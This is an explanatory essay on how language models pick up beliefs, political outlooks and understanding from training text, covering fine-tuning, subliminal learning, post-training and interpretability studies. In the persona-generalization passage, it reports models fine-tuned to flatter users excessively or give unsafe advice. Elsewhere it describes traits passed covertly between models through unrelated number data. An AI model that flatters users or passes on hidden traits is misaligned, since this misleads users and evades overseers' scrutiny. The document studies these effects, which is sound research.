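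Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes a published study of 24 models and 13,000 questions. The newer models (GPT-4o and later) were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. When the belief was somebody else's, as in "Mary believes that", their accuracy fell by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older models. Questions about what the columnist thinks also concern somebody else's belief, so the newer models' main weakness would hardly affect them.

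Even the weakness with users' beliefs seems to come mostly from misunderstanding the question. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) repeated the test on ten open-weight models with 18 phrasings. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, and with "I seriously doubt", the models did better on false claims. On false claims, models gave the right answer about the user's belief 25% of the time when their written reasoning checked whether the claim was true, compared with 76% when it didn't.

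Telling the models not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false beliefs from 48% to 81%, averaged over four phrasings including "I believe" and "I think". Telling them to check the facts lowered it to 37%. The models could therefore usually report the belief, but tended to answer whether it was true instead. About a fifth of the answers were still wrong when the models were told not to check, and Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models.

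Conversations are harder, because people come and go and each hears only part of what the others say. The LessWrong post *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a new run of FANToM, a 2023 test of whether models can track who knows what in a conversation. On its strictest measure, which requires correct answers to every question about a scenario, GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023 and people scored 87.5. In the new run, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. In one failure, Claude answered as if a man knew a story told before he joined the conversation. The comparison is approximate, because the new run used a fifth of the scenarios and a different grading method, and some of the expected answers were questionable.

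*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could bring about a belief in someone else by planning and acting rather than talking. On the tasks that involved false beliefs, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and human participants about 55%. To do this, a model must keep another person's beliefs about the situation separate from its own, at least during the task.

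These abilities make attribution possible, but they don't show that training relies on it. Slocum and colleagues' models could recognize a document as untrustworthy when asked, yet had still absorbed its contents. A model might likewise describe the columnist's view of the index accurately and still repeat her claim, without attribution, to a user who has never heard of her.

### From facts to opinions

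All 24 claims in *Believe It or Not* were factual, and Slocum and colleagues say that implanting values may be different. The columnist's essays mix factual claims with values. One claim, that the inflation index leaves out market stalls, is a fact. Another, that the ministry chose this definition because it produces a flattering figure, is an explanation, which evidence could support or undermine. A third, that the government should scrap the index, is a judgement about what matters.

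Tests of belief depth suit the fact best. They suit the explanation fairly well, because it also has consequences that a model could infer, such as what the ministry will do when the figure stops being flattering. They suit the judgement poorly, because there is no agreed answer on whether "the government should scrap the index" is true against which to check a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones, and no estimate of a bakery's costs depends on it.

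The results on plausibility don't carry over easily either. The false law of gravity was brittle because it conflicted with a lot of other knowledge. A judgement about the index might be easier to implant because it can't conflict with physics, or harder because it can conflict with values that developers reinforced in post-training. How openly the training text expresses a judgement could also matter. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares training sentences from which a belief is easier or harder to infer.

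A new factual belief can also change a model's opinions without changing its values. Suppose the essays convince a model that the ministry altered the definition of unemployment just before an election. If the model already disapproves of deception, it may start advising users to distrust the ministry's figures and so sound like the columnist. To test whether it has adopted more than her facts, a researcher could ask it about a statistics office in another country that she never mentioned and that has no history of changing its definitions. A model that had learned only what the ministry did would have no reason to suspect this office, whereas the columnist would still ask who benefits from its figures.

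## Whether training passes on the outlook behind a text

A model can pick up a fact from an essay more easily than the author's outlook, because authors seldom state their outlook. For example, a columnist may explain statistics by the interests of whoever publishes them without ever writing that she does so. Her readers infer the habit from her reactions to one statistic after another. If a researcher fine-tuned a model on only a few hundred of her one-line reactions, such as "Convenient, two weeks before the budget", the model could learn her phrases, her sour tone, or the suspicion behind both.

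An experiment from October 2026 tested nearly the same thing, using beliefs about oneself instead of beliefs about statistics.

### Training on reactions alone

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, by Yuqi Wu and a team of engineers and psychiatrists, starts from a theory by the psychiatrist Aaron Beck that underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that people's reactions come from core beliefs about themselves, such as that they are incapable or unlovable. A core belief affects what someone thinks when a bus is late, what they notice and remember, how they explain events, and whether they try. Core beliefs are close to perspectives in Camp's sense, but they concern only the self.

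Wu and colleagues used six beliefs about oneself: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of each. They combined 173 everyday situations with ten questions that ask for an immediate reaction, such as "What went through your mind?" For each of 343 combinations, GPT-4o wrote six short replies, each as someone who held one of the beliefs. Software rejected replies that named the belief or explained the speaker's own thinking. The team then fine-tuned ten open-weight models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights, separately on each belief's replies. The training data for the six versions of each model had the same situations and questions, so only the replies differed.

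There were three rival predictions about what a model would learn from, say, the "incapable" replies:

- If it learned only their wording, its answers to other kinds of question might change, but in no consistent direction.
- If it learned their gloomy tone, it would move towards all three negative beliefs alike.
- If it learned the belief, it would move towards "incapable" more than towards "worthless" or "unlovable".

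To tell these apart, clinicians wrote an inventory of 96 situations, each with a question and six possible replies, one for each belief. Nine clinical raters who didn't know the intended answers matched 79.5% of the replies to the right belief, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The models did not write anything in this test. The researchers calculated a score for each reply:

score = (1/n) × Σ log p(t)

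Here n is the number of tokens in the reply, and p(t) is the probability the model gives to token t given the situation, the question and the earlier tokens. Averaging keeps long replies from scoring badly just because of their length. The reply with the highest score counted as the model's choice.

The inventory covers eight kinds of response. The team left out immediate thoughts, which the models had been trained on, and two others that overlapped with the training replies. The table shows how much more often the models chose the trained belief on the remaining five.

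| Kind of response | What the question asks | Increase across the ten models (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Core belief | How the person describes themselves in general | 19.4 to 31.9 |
| Intermediate belief | What rule the person lives by | 19.4 to 30.6 |
| Coping | What the person does | 8.3 to 22.2 |
| Attention and memory | What the person notices or remembers | 8.3 to 20.8 |
| Attribution | Why the event happened | 9.7 to 23.6 |

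Before training, the models chose each belief 16.7% of the time on average. After training, they chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, depending on the model, an increase of 14 to 24 percentage points averaged over the five kinds of response. They still chose a different belief on most items, but the increase appeared in every model and for every kind of response.

### Wording, tone or belief

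Similarity in wording explains only a little of this. None of the inventory's replies appeared word for word in the training text. When the items were ranked by how closely their correct reply resembled that text, the most similar third shifted by 39 points and the least similar third still shifted by 15. The team also split the training sentences by how easily a reader could infer the belief from them. Training on the less obvious half produced a smaller change overall, but the change spread to the other kinds of response in about the same proportion.

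Tone explains much more. For each of the ten models, Wu and colleagues used results from the other nine to predict how its choices would change. Whether the trained belief was positive or negative accounted for 30% of the variation on its own, and adding the particular belief raised this to 40%. When a model chose a reply with the right tone, it chose the trained belief 46% to 52% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from tone alone. Training on "unlovable" increased choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable", though the clinical raters also confused these two more often than any other pair of negative beliefs. The models apparently learned both a mood and a more specific belief.

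The models may also have learned to bring up a particular topic. Models trained on a negative belief became more likely to choose its opposite than other positive replies, so training on "incapable" also made "capable" somewhat more likely. The researchers take this as a sign that the changes follow the three areas of Beck's theory. A simpler explanation is that the models had become more likely to talk about competence, favourably or not. Training on the columnist's reactions might similarly make a model mention a figure's publisher more often, sometimes to vouch for that publisher.

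The best evidence for the belief comes from tasks unrelated to the inventory. When the team added "I don't know" as an option to factual multiple-choice questions, models trained on "incapable" gave it a probability 6.8 to 15.8 points higher than models trained on "capable". Without the option, the two versions got about the same number of questions right. On questions that both could answer, the "incapable" version was still 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose "I don't know". Copying can't account for this, because the phrase occurred in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" training replies, and in 5 of the "worthless" replies, which had a smaller effect.

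As in the tests of belief depth, these questions did not mention what the model had learned. The results were mixed. One other prediction, that models trained on "worthless" would be less likely to state a need of their own, held in every set of models the team tested. Training on "unlovable" had no clear effect on behaviour, and none of the beliefs changed how readily a model went along with a user's wrong answer.

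### Whose reactions they are, and what they respond to

The same sentences had the most effect when the model was trained to produce them as its own replies in a conversation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average increase was 22.0 points in that format, 16.5 when the text introduced the sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam, 13.8 when they were entries in the model's own thought record, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Two other models showed the same order. The word "I" did not explain the difference, because the first-person thought record had less effect than the report about Sam.

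Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements about Sam more than their judgements about themselves, so they retained some information about whose thoughts these were. But their judgements about themselves still changed, as did their judgements about Jordan, who never appeared in training. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that warning labels did little to stop models from absorbing plausible false claims. With a byline above the columnist's essays, a model would probably absorb less of her outlook, but still some of it.

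A less prominent result is stronger evidence against the idea that the models acquired an outlook. The researchers measured how likely Llama 3.1 8B was to give each reply after the prompt "Say something", and subtracted this from the reply's score in the inventory to isolate the part of the model's preference that depended on the situation. The increase fell from about 22 points to 6.1, and it no longer favoured the trained belief over others with the same tone. The model had mostly learned to say such things whatever had happened. In Beck's theory, a belief about competence should matter more in an exam than in a quarrel with a friend, but none of the ten models showed that pattern.

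If the columnist's reactions worked the same way, the model would cast doubt on every figure, including the ministry's embarrassing count of uninspected bridges, which she would believe. Doubt that appears on every subject looks impressively broad, but it is cruder than a perspective, which responds to differences between cases.

The study has other, less important limits. The effect shrank to between 44% and 88% of its original size when the researchers removed the instruction used in training or told the model it was a helpful assistant. All the training text was synthetic English, and the researchers did not test long conversations or evidence against the belief. They also found part of a mechanism. They used only the items on immediate thoughts to estimate the direction in which training had changed a model's internal activity. Adding that direction to an untrained model reproduced 30%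 to 60% of the effect on the other kinds of response, which suggests that the different kinds of response partly share a source inside the model.

### Politics learned from other subjects

Political outlooks can spread in a similar way. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose. The model's answers on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste moved to the right. Left-leaning answers to the same economics questions moved it to the left. Fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, moved it left almost as far. Its answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed.

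The fine-tuned models were sometimes much more extreme than their training text. Graham and colleagues asked the models open questions about various groups of people. The model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the original model never did. An economist can favour low taxes without holding such views, so if the model was inferring what sort of author writes this way, it exaggerated how extreme that author would be.

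Some of the shift may not have involved an outlook. The right-leaning models also preferred to turn right at a fork in the road and to stir clockwise. Neither preference follows from conservative economics, so the models were probably following associations of the word "right". Rewriting the economics answers in a chatbot's usual style, with the same content, weakened the political shift, so the models were responding to the academic style as well as to the arguments.

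In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states. The first was expected to become more conservative and the second more liberal, but their answers to political questions changed in much the same way. For example, both became more supportive of gun rights, and both supported abortion. Each had trained on fewer than 100 team names, and both were often incoherent when asked to explain their new answers. They may have learned only to state opinions where the original model declined to.

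Another experiment separated style from content. A researcher had GPT-4o mini rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by Alfred Russel Wallace, the Victorian naturalist, in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. A model rated nearly all of the rewrites politically neutral. After fine-tuning on these rewrites, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the political compass test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic scale and a scale from libertarian to authoritarian. The effect was smaller but still present when half the passages kept their original wording.

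If those passages reflected any outlook, it was Wallace's. The model must have got the authoritarian views from pretraining, where Trump's style and politics appear together. Fine-tuning only had to indicate which writer to resemble, as the persona selection model would predict. A model that had seen little of the columnist's writing in pretraining would not connect her style with her politics, so it would have to learn her outlook from the judgements in her essays.

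One reader said the experiment repeated earlier findings that hints about a person's tastes make a model behave like that person. The researcher had suggested that assistants tend to sound left-wing because post-training rewards a style associated with left-wing writers. A critic replied that a merely helpful and honest character would more likely avoid politics, and that developers directly train their models not to say anything too right-wing. Another reader asked how the result differed from subliminal learning, since one OpenAI model had written the training text for another.

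### Traits hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through text that has nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and others reported it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment. The researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction saying that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal, though it has seen neither the instruction nor any mention of an animal.

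A human reader could study the numbers for years without learning anything about cats. The preference slightly changes which digits the teacher chooses, and a student that learns to choose the same digits can acquire the preference as a side effect. The columnist's reactions are different because any competent reader could work out from their meaning what she thinks of official figures.

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning in open-weight models depends on an efficient but restricted method of fine-tuning called LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction made of two much smaller tables of numbers:

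W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

W₀ is a table of the model's original weights, B and A are the small tables, α sets the size of the correction, and r, the rank, limits the correction's complexity. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table, ordinary fine-tuning can adjust 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts only 64,000. A preference for cats passed on most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at much higher or lower ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. A restricted correction may be unable to reproduce the teacher's digits without also bringing in the preference.

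The effect also depended on the exact prompt. In one test, a student model's answers mentioned wolves 50% of the time when the prompt began with the same standard introduction as in training, and 13% of the time without it. By contrast, Wu and colleagues' models kept about half or more of the trained belief in other roles. Their training sentences came from GPT-4o and affected models from three other families, so a hidden signal between related models is an unlikely explanation. However, they used LoRA, so they did not show that the effect also occurs with ordinary fine-tuning.

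Other evidence suggests that traits carried by meaning don't depend on LoRA. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice, or to flatter users excessively, on one subject. They then measured how often the models did the same on others. The two rates were related by a simple formula:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

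Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a is −0.5 and b is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the home repair rate would rise to 54%. For one of the Qwen models, b differed by at most 0.13 between LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning.

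The slope b depended on the trait and on which part of the model the researchers trained. Unsafe advice spread less when they trained only the last three layers, those closest to the output. Flattery spread almost completely to the new subjects in either case. Mukherjee and colleagues could predict a model's behaviour on new subjects from a line fitted to the other models, quite accurately for flattery and less accurately for unsafe advice. Unsafe advice and flattery are cruder than the columnist's outlook, but a researcher could use the same method to compare how often a model questions the publisher of an economic figure with how often it questions the source of a restaurant's rating.

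### Style without the rest

Training can also pass on an author's manner without passing on other traits. One experiment used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as teachers. Each answered 1,000 ordinary requests while imitating one of the others. The researchers removed the models' names from the answers, fine-tuned three student models on them in 36 runs, and then asked the students which model they were.

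When one model imitated another, such as Gemini writing like Claude, students trained on its answers wrote a little more like the imitated model. Their writing moved about 11 points towards that model, as measured by a program trained to recognize the three teachers' writing. The students claimed to be the imitated model 0.3 points more often, which is indistinguishable from zero. They continued to name the family of the model that had written the answers, and did so about 18 points more often than students trained on human answers.

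The imitation was incomplete, since the program still found more of the real writer than of the imitated model in nearly all the students' writing. The students may have responded to whatever the teachers failed to disguise. The name a model gives itself is also a poor measure of its outlook, so the experiment can't show which teacher's way of weighing evidence the students learned. The experiment does show that a model can learn a writing style without learning everything that normally goes with it.

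Two other researchers tested whether the people who rate a chatbot's answers pass on their opinions through their ratings. They collected about 600 pairs of answers per country from raters in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. In every pair, a rater had clearly preferred one answer, and the conversations came from a category without set political or moral topics. For each country, the researchers trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model to favour the answers that country's raters preferred. They then compared the models' opinions with international surveys.

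None of the models reliably matched the opinions of its own raters' country better than those of other countries. All four were closest to American and British opinion, probably because of what the model had learned in pretraining. The American and British versions differed slightly in style, with the American one using more colons and the British one more question marks. But only three of the 22 features the researchers measured differed reliably, and about one would do so by chance.

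A person's choice between two chatbot answers about a holiday reveals much less of their outlook than a sentence they wrote. Raters in the same country also disagree with one another, whereas the replies in each of Wu and colleagues' training sets all came from a single belief. The model was tiny, with 500 million weights, so a larger one trained on more ratings might show an effect.

### From one voice to millions

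In most of the experiments where an outlook spread, the training text was uniform. Every economics answer leaned the same way, and every reaction came from the same belief. A pretraining collection includes writing by the columnist, by the press officers she annoys, and by economists who disagree with both, so a model predicts the text better if it learns several attitudes and when to expect each.

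*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) found evidence that language models absorb the outlooks behind the texts they are trained on. The study examined how eight models represent about 9,500 common words, and placed each word on scales such as good to bad and liberal to conservative. In Llama 3.1 8B, these two scales were almost uncorrelated (0.02) when the prompt gave no role. When the prompt said "Respond as an American liberal Democrat", words nearer to "liberal" were also nearer to "good", with a correlation of 0.75. When the prompt gave a conservative role, words nearer to "conservative" were nearer to "good".

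Each role favored its own side, as expected, but the associations of other concepts changed too. The models associated "collective" with "strong" and "successful" in the liberal role, but hardly at all in the conservative role. Kozlowski and colleagues then trained two separate, much simpler word models, one on liberal and one on conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between these two models matched the differences between the roles fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.64. A large model trained on text from both sides can therefore reproduce part of the way each side connects its ideas. However, all eight large models had been through post-training, and few outlooks are expressed in as much text as these two.

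Conflicting text also weakens the effect of fine-tuning. When Wu and colleagues replaced some of the replies expressing one negative belief with replies expressing the other two, the model's preference for the original belief dropped 6.2 points more than it did with neutral replacements. After Graham and colleagues mixed their economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning model remained significantly shifted on only two of ten topics.

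These mixtures exaggerate the effect of disagreement in one respect. The prompts gave no indication of which belief the next reply would express, so training the model toward one belief worked against the others. In pretraining, the earlier text often indicates which outlook will follow, so a model can learn one without giving up another.

Tice and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they varied the pretraining data itself. They added documents about well-behaved AI systems that described situations from one set of test questions. The models made fewer bad choices on that set, and their rate of bad choices also fell from 40% to 6% on a second set that the documents did not cover. Adding the documents only during the last tenth of training achieved most of the benefit. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the first set but had no effect on the second.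 A consistent body of text can therefore shift a model's general tendencies even when the rest of the data contains plenty of contrary material. However, the added text made up about 1% of the data and described AI assistants, the role the models played in the test. A newspaper columnist's work would make up a much smaller share and would not describe that role.

Post-training is much more like the uniform experiments, since developers reward one way of answering. For a common form of it, the ideal result is

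new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where a larger β lets the model move further from where it started. Suppose that a base model gives an individualist and a collectivist answer equal probability, and that the individualist answer earns 0.1 more reward. With β at 10, its probability rises to 73%. With β at 50, it rises to over 99%. A slight preference among raters can become nearly the only view a user sees.

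In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models towards one side of cultural differences, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the opposite side when told to. In most of these failures, the models could no longer tell which answer expressed the opposite side, and they seldom refused to answer. Further training only on telling the two sides apart restored much of the ability, and the models mostly kept their new default.

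The word "role" fits an outlook better when the model can drop it on request than when the model has come to have trouble recognizing the alternatives. Dierking and colleagues deliberately isolated a single training signal, so an ordinary assistant may lose less of its ability to recognize other outlooks, but their results show how one of the many outlooks learned in pretraining could become the model's own.

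Fine-tuning on uniform text is therefore a poor guide to what pretraining does with disputed outlooks such as the columnist's. It is probably a better guide for assumptions that nearly all authors share, such as the belief that losing a job is bad, because a model gains little from tying these to particular writers.

Researchers could test this by pretraining small models on reactions from many invented authors. Most of these authors would disagree about whether to trust official figures but share some other habit, such as blaming every event on someone's carelessness. If the explanation is right, a model's output would cast doubt on the figures only when the text seemed to be by an author who distrusted them, but would blame carelessness whoever seemed to be writing.

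## What a model can understand from text alone

A model could pick up the columnist's suspicion of official figures and still have little idea what an inflation index measures. Unlike most of her readers, a model trained only on text has never paid rent or noticed the price of bread going up. Bender and Koller use their octopus thought experiment to argue that such a model never learns what her words mean. But Kvanvig, Grimm and Hills all tie understanding to a grasp of connections, and researchers can examine a model's internals to see whether it has formed such connections.

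Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, sort the findings into three kinds of understanding, from the most basic to the most advanced:

- Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can appear, such as its names in several languages.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects things with facts about them, and keeps up when the facts change.
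- Principled understanding connects many separate facts through a rule that produces them all.

### Concepts as directions

A passage may call the Golden Gate Bridge "the orange bridge in San Francisco" instead of naming it, or may discuss it in Greek. A model that uses a single internal representation for all these descriptions can apply what it learned from one to continue another, so training a model to predict text encourages it to form such a representation. Researchers call this representation a feature.

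As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers. A feature seems to correspond to a direction, meaning a particular pattern across the whole list. There is room for many more nearly independent directions than there are numbers in the list, though features that overlap interfere with each other slightly. To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a sum:

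x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the model's activity, b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once, so nearly every f is zero for any given token.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature was most active when the text referred to the Golden Gate Bridge, and weakly active for similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Anthropic reports that it also responded to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

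The researchers then changed the feature's strength, a technique called steering. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of saying that it had none. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a version that the public could use for 24 hours. This version advised users to spend $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The researchers produced this behavior without retraining the model or telling it to talk about bridges.

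Beckmann and Queloz compare the feature to a human concept because it unites many descriptions of one thing and affects what the model writes. However, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that when this feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. That is compatible with Templeton and colleagues' results, since they found a close match only when the feature was strongly active, but it means that the name describes only part of what the feature does. Steering the feature at ten times its maximum shows that it can make the model write about the bridge, but this is weaker evidence of how the model uses the feature the rest of the time, because such a state never occurs in normal use.

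A researcher could look for a similar feature in the model fine-tuned on the columnist's essays, one that becomes active whenever the publisher of a figure stands to gain from it. If the same feature responded to figures on rents, burglaries and restaurant ratings, the model would have a concept that connects her complaints, but it might not share her suspicion. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, and warned that knowing about lies is different from lying. To test whether the model shared her suspicion, the researcher would have to suppress the feature and check whether the model stopped questioning publishers in its advice about the two towns.

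### Facts that change

Concepts become more useful when a model connects them with facts. Beckmann and Queloz give a simplified example of how this could work. When the bridge feature is active, the weights in one part of a layer activate other features, such as "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937". Later layers can use these features to answer a question about the bridge. Experiments that interfere with this part of the network support the general account, although real features are more entangled than those in the example.

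Many facts, unlike the location of a bridge, change in the course of a text. The best evidence that a model can follow such changes comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

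Kenneth Li and others trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but the model learned to predict legal moves. The researchers had removed all games with one particular opening, a quarter of the possible games, and the model could still predict legal moves in those games. They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activity. Simple probes failed to identify black and white discs, but more complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. Neel Nanda and others later found that simple probes worked almost perfectly if they classified discs as "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, rather than as black or white.

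Both teams also altered the internal record of the board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, so it must have been using the record to choose moves.

This model was in a similar position to the octopus on the cable. It received only sequences of symbols, yet it reconstructed the hidden situation that produced them. Bender and Koller could reply that the model doesn't know its symbols refer to discs on a board, or that anyone is trying to win. But the result undermines the idea that learning from form alone teaches only which symbols tend to go together.

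It is less clear how far the Othello result applies to ordinary text. An Othello board has 64 squares, and the moves determine everything on it, whereas an article about the economy leaves out most of the economy. Even in Othello, the model seemed to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game. Beckmann and Queloz report a suggestion that simpler rules of thumb are enough by then.

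### How a network learned to add on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine is two. Modular addition works the same way on a clock of any size. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with their answers. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols did not show that 71 is larger than 55 or that 56 comes after 55.

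The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others, as if it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It placed the numbers around a circle, so that adding two numbers meant making one rotation after another. A network can do this with multiplication and addition because of a rule from trigonometry:

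cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network then gave each possible answer c a score that was close to

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where a and b are the numbers to add. The sum runs over several values of k, each of which corresponds to a circle that the numbers go around at a different speed. In the main experiment, the network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For 55 + 71, the answer 13 makes a + b − c equal to 113. Every rotation is then a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1 and the score is 5 if all five speeds count equally. The answer 14 leaves every rotation short of a whole number of turns, and its five cosines add up to about −2. With k = 1 alone, the right answer would score 1 and 14 would score 0.998, a gap too small to be reliable. Combining several speeds widens the gap. The network doesn't have to subtract 113, because going around the circle does that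 automatically.

When Nanda and colleagues removed the five speeds from the network's calculations, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Removing the other 95% of the possible speeds improved accuracy slightly. They also found that the network developed its method gradually, though the improvement looked sudden. It first memorized answers, then built the circular method alongside them. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only after a training penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers. Without such a penalty, grokking did not occur.

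Beckmann and Queloz argue that this network meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, since it replaced thousands of separate facts with the rule behind them and could handle new cases. That seems too generous by Hills's standard, because the network can't explain a sum to anyone. It also can't add on a clock with 115 positions, which is the kind of similar but not identical case that Hills's test requires. Still, this example shows that a network can start by memorizing and end up with a general method that nobody stated in the training data.

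Correct answers alone don't show which method a network uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier research in which changing the training settings led networks to learn different mechanisms for modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how the circular method arises from random starting weights.

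### Good methods beside bad ones

Large models also contain general methods, but they seldom depend on just one. When a version of Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one process estimated that the sum was around 92 while others worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms. It includes sophisticated methods, shallow rules of thumb, and memorized text, all running in parallel, apparently with nothing to ensure that the best one determines the output.

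Models can, for example, contain a mechanism that checks whether a logical argument's conclusion follows from its premises. They are still less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid one that all apples are fruits, because other mechanisms react to the strange content. People make similar mistakes, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at noticing and overriding shortcuts. A model can therefore get many answers right without showing whether it used a good method.

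A model fine-tuned on the columnist's essays could likewise have learned both how she actually judges figures and the slogan that she distrusts them all. Both lead to the same conclusion about most statistics, so the slogan would cause few errors in training and might never disappear. The ministry's embarrassing count of uninspected bridges is a useful test because they lead to different conclusions about it.

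Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish rules a model learned in training from rules it discovers while working on a new problem. They report that discovery is usually harder for models. The mathematical results of 2026 show that newer models can make such discoveries, at least where a computer can check them.

### Right definitions and wrong uses

The strongest evidence against crediting models with understanding comes from cases where they explain a concept well and then misuse it. In an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme, but then chose a word that didn't rhyme when completing a poem in that scheme. When asked about its choice, it recognized that the words didn't rhyme.

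Mancoridis and colleagues start from the reason that exams work for people. A student who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and will also write it wrongly, in the same way each time. Human misunderstandings of a concept are few and systematic, so a small number of questions can rule them all out. Suppose that f*(x) is the correct verdict on an example x, and f(x) is the verdict of a particular person or model. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if any person who gets all of S right must have f = f*. A model has Potemkin understanding if

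f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were supposedly impressive fronts with nothing behind them.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and took a correct definition as the initial sign that a model understood a concept. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misjudged over a quarter of the examples shown to them, compared with the half expected from guessing, and failed about 40% of the tasks that required them to write or edit an example.

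The argument depends on the claim that a person who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues support this with examples of mistakes that such a person would not make, but they did not give people the same tasks and compare the error rates. Some of the tasks, such as spotting psychological biases in Reddit posts, look hard for people too. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy but miss it in a friend's story. Peter, who opposes sexism but keeps failing to recognize subtle cases, could presumably define it as well. If ordinary people have gaps like these, some of what the study calls Potemkin understanding is partial understanding, which comes in degrees.

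Another of their tests needs no comparison with people. A model wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged in a separate conversation whether what it had written was an example. On a scale where 0 means no contradictions and 1 is the level of guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61. This is good evidence that both models applied concepts inconsistently. But o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason in writing before they answer, scored 0.03 and 0.04, so learning from text does not inevitably lead to these contradictions.

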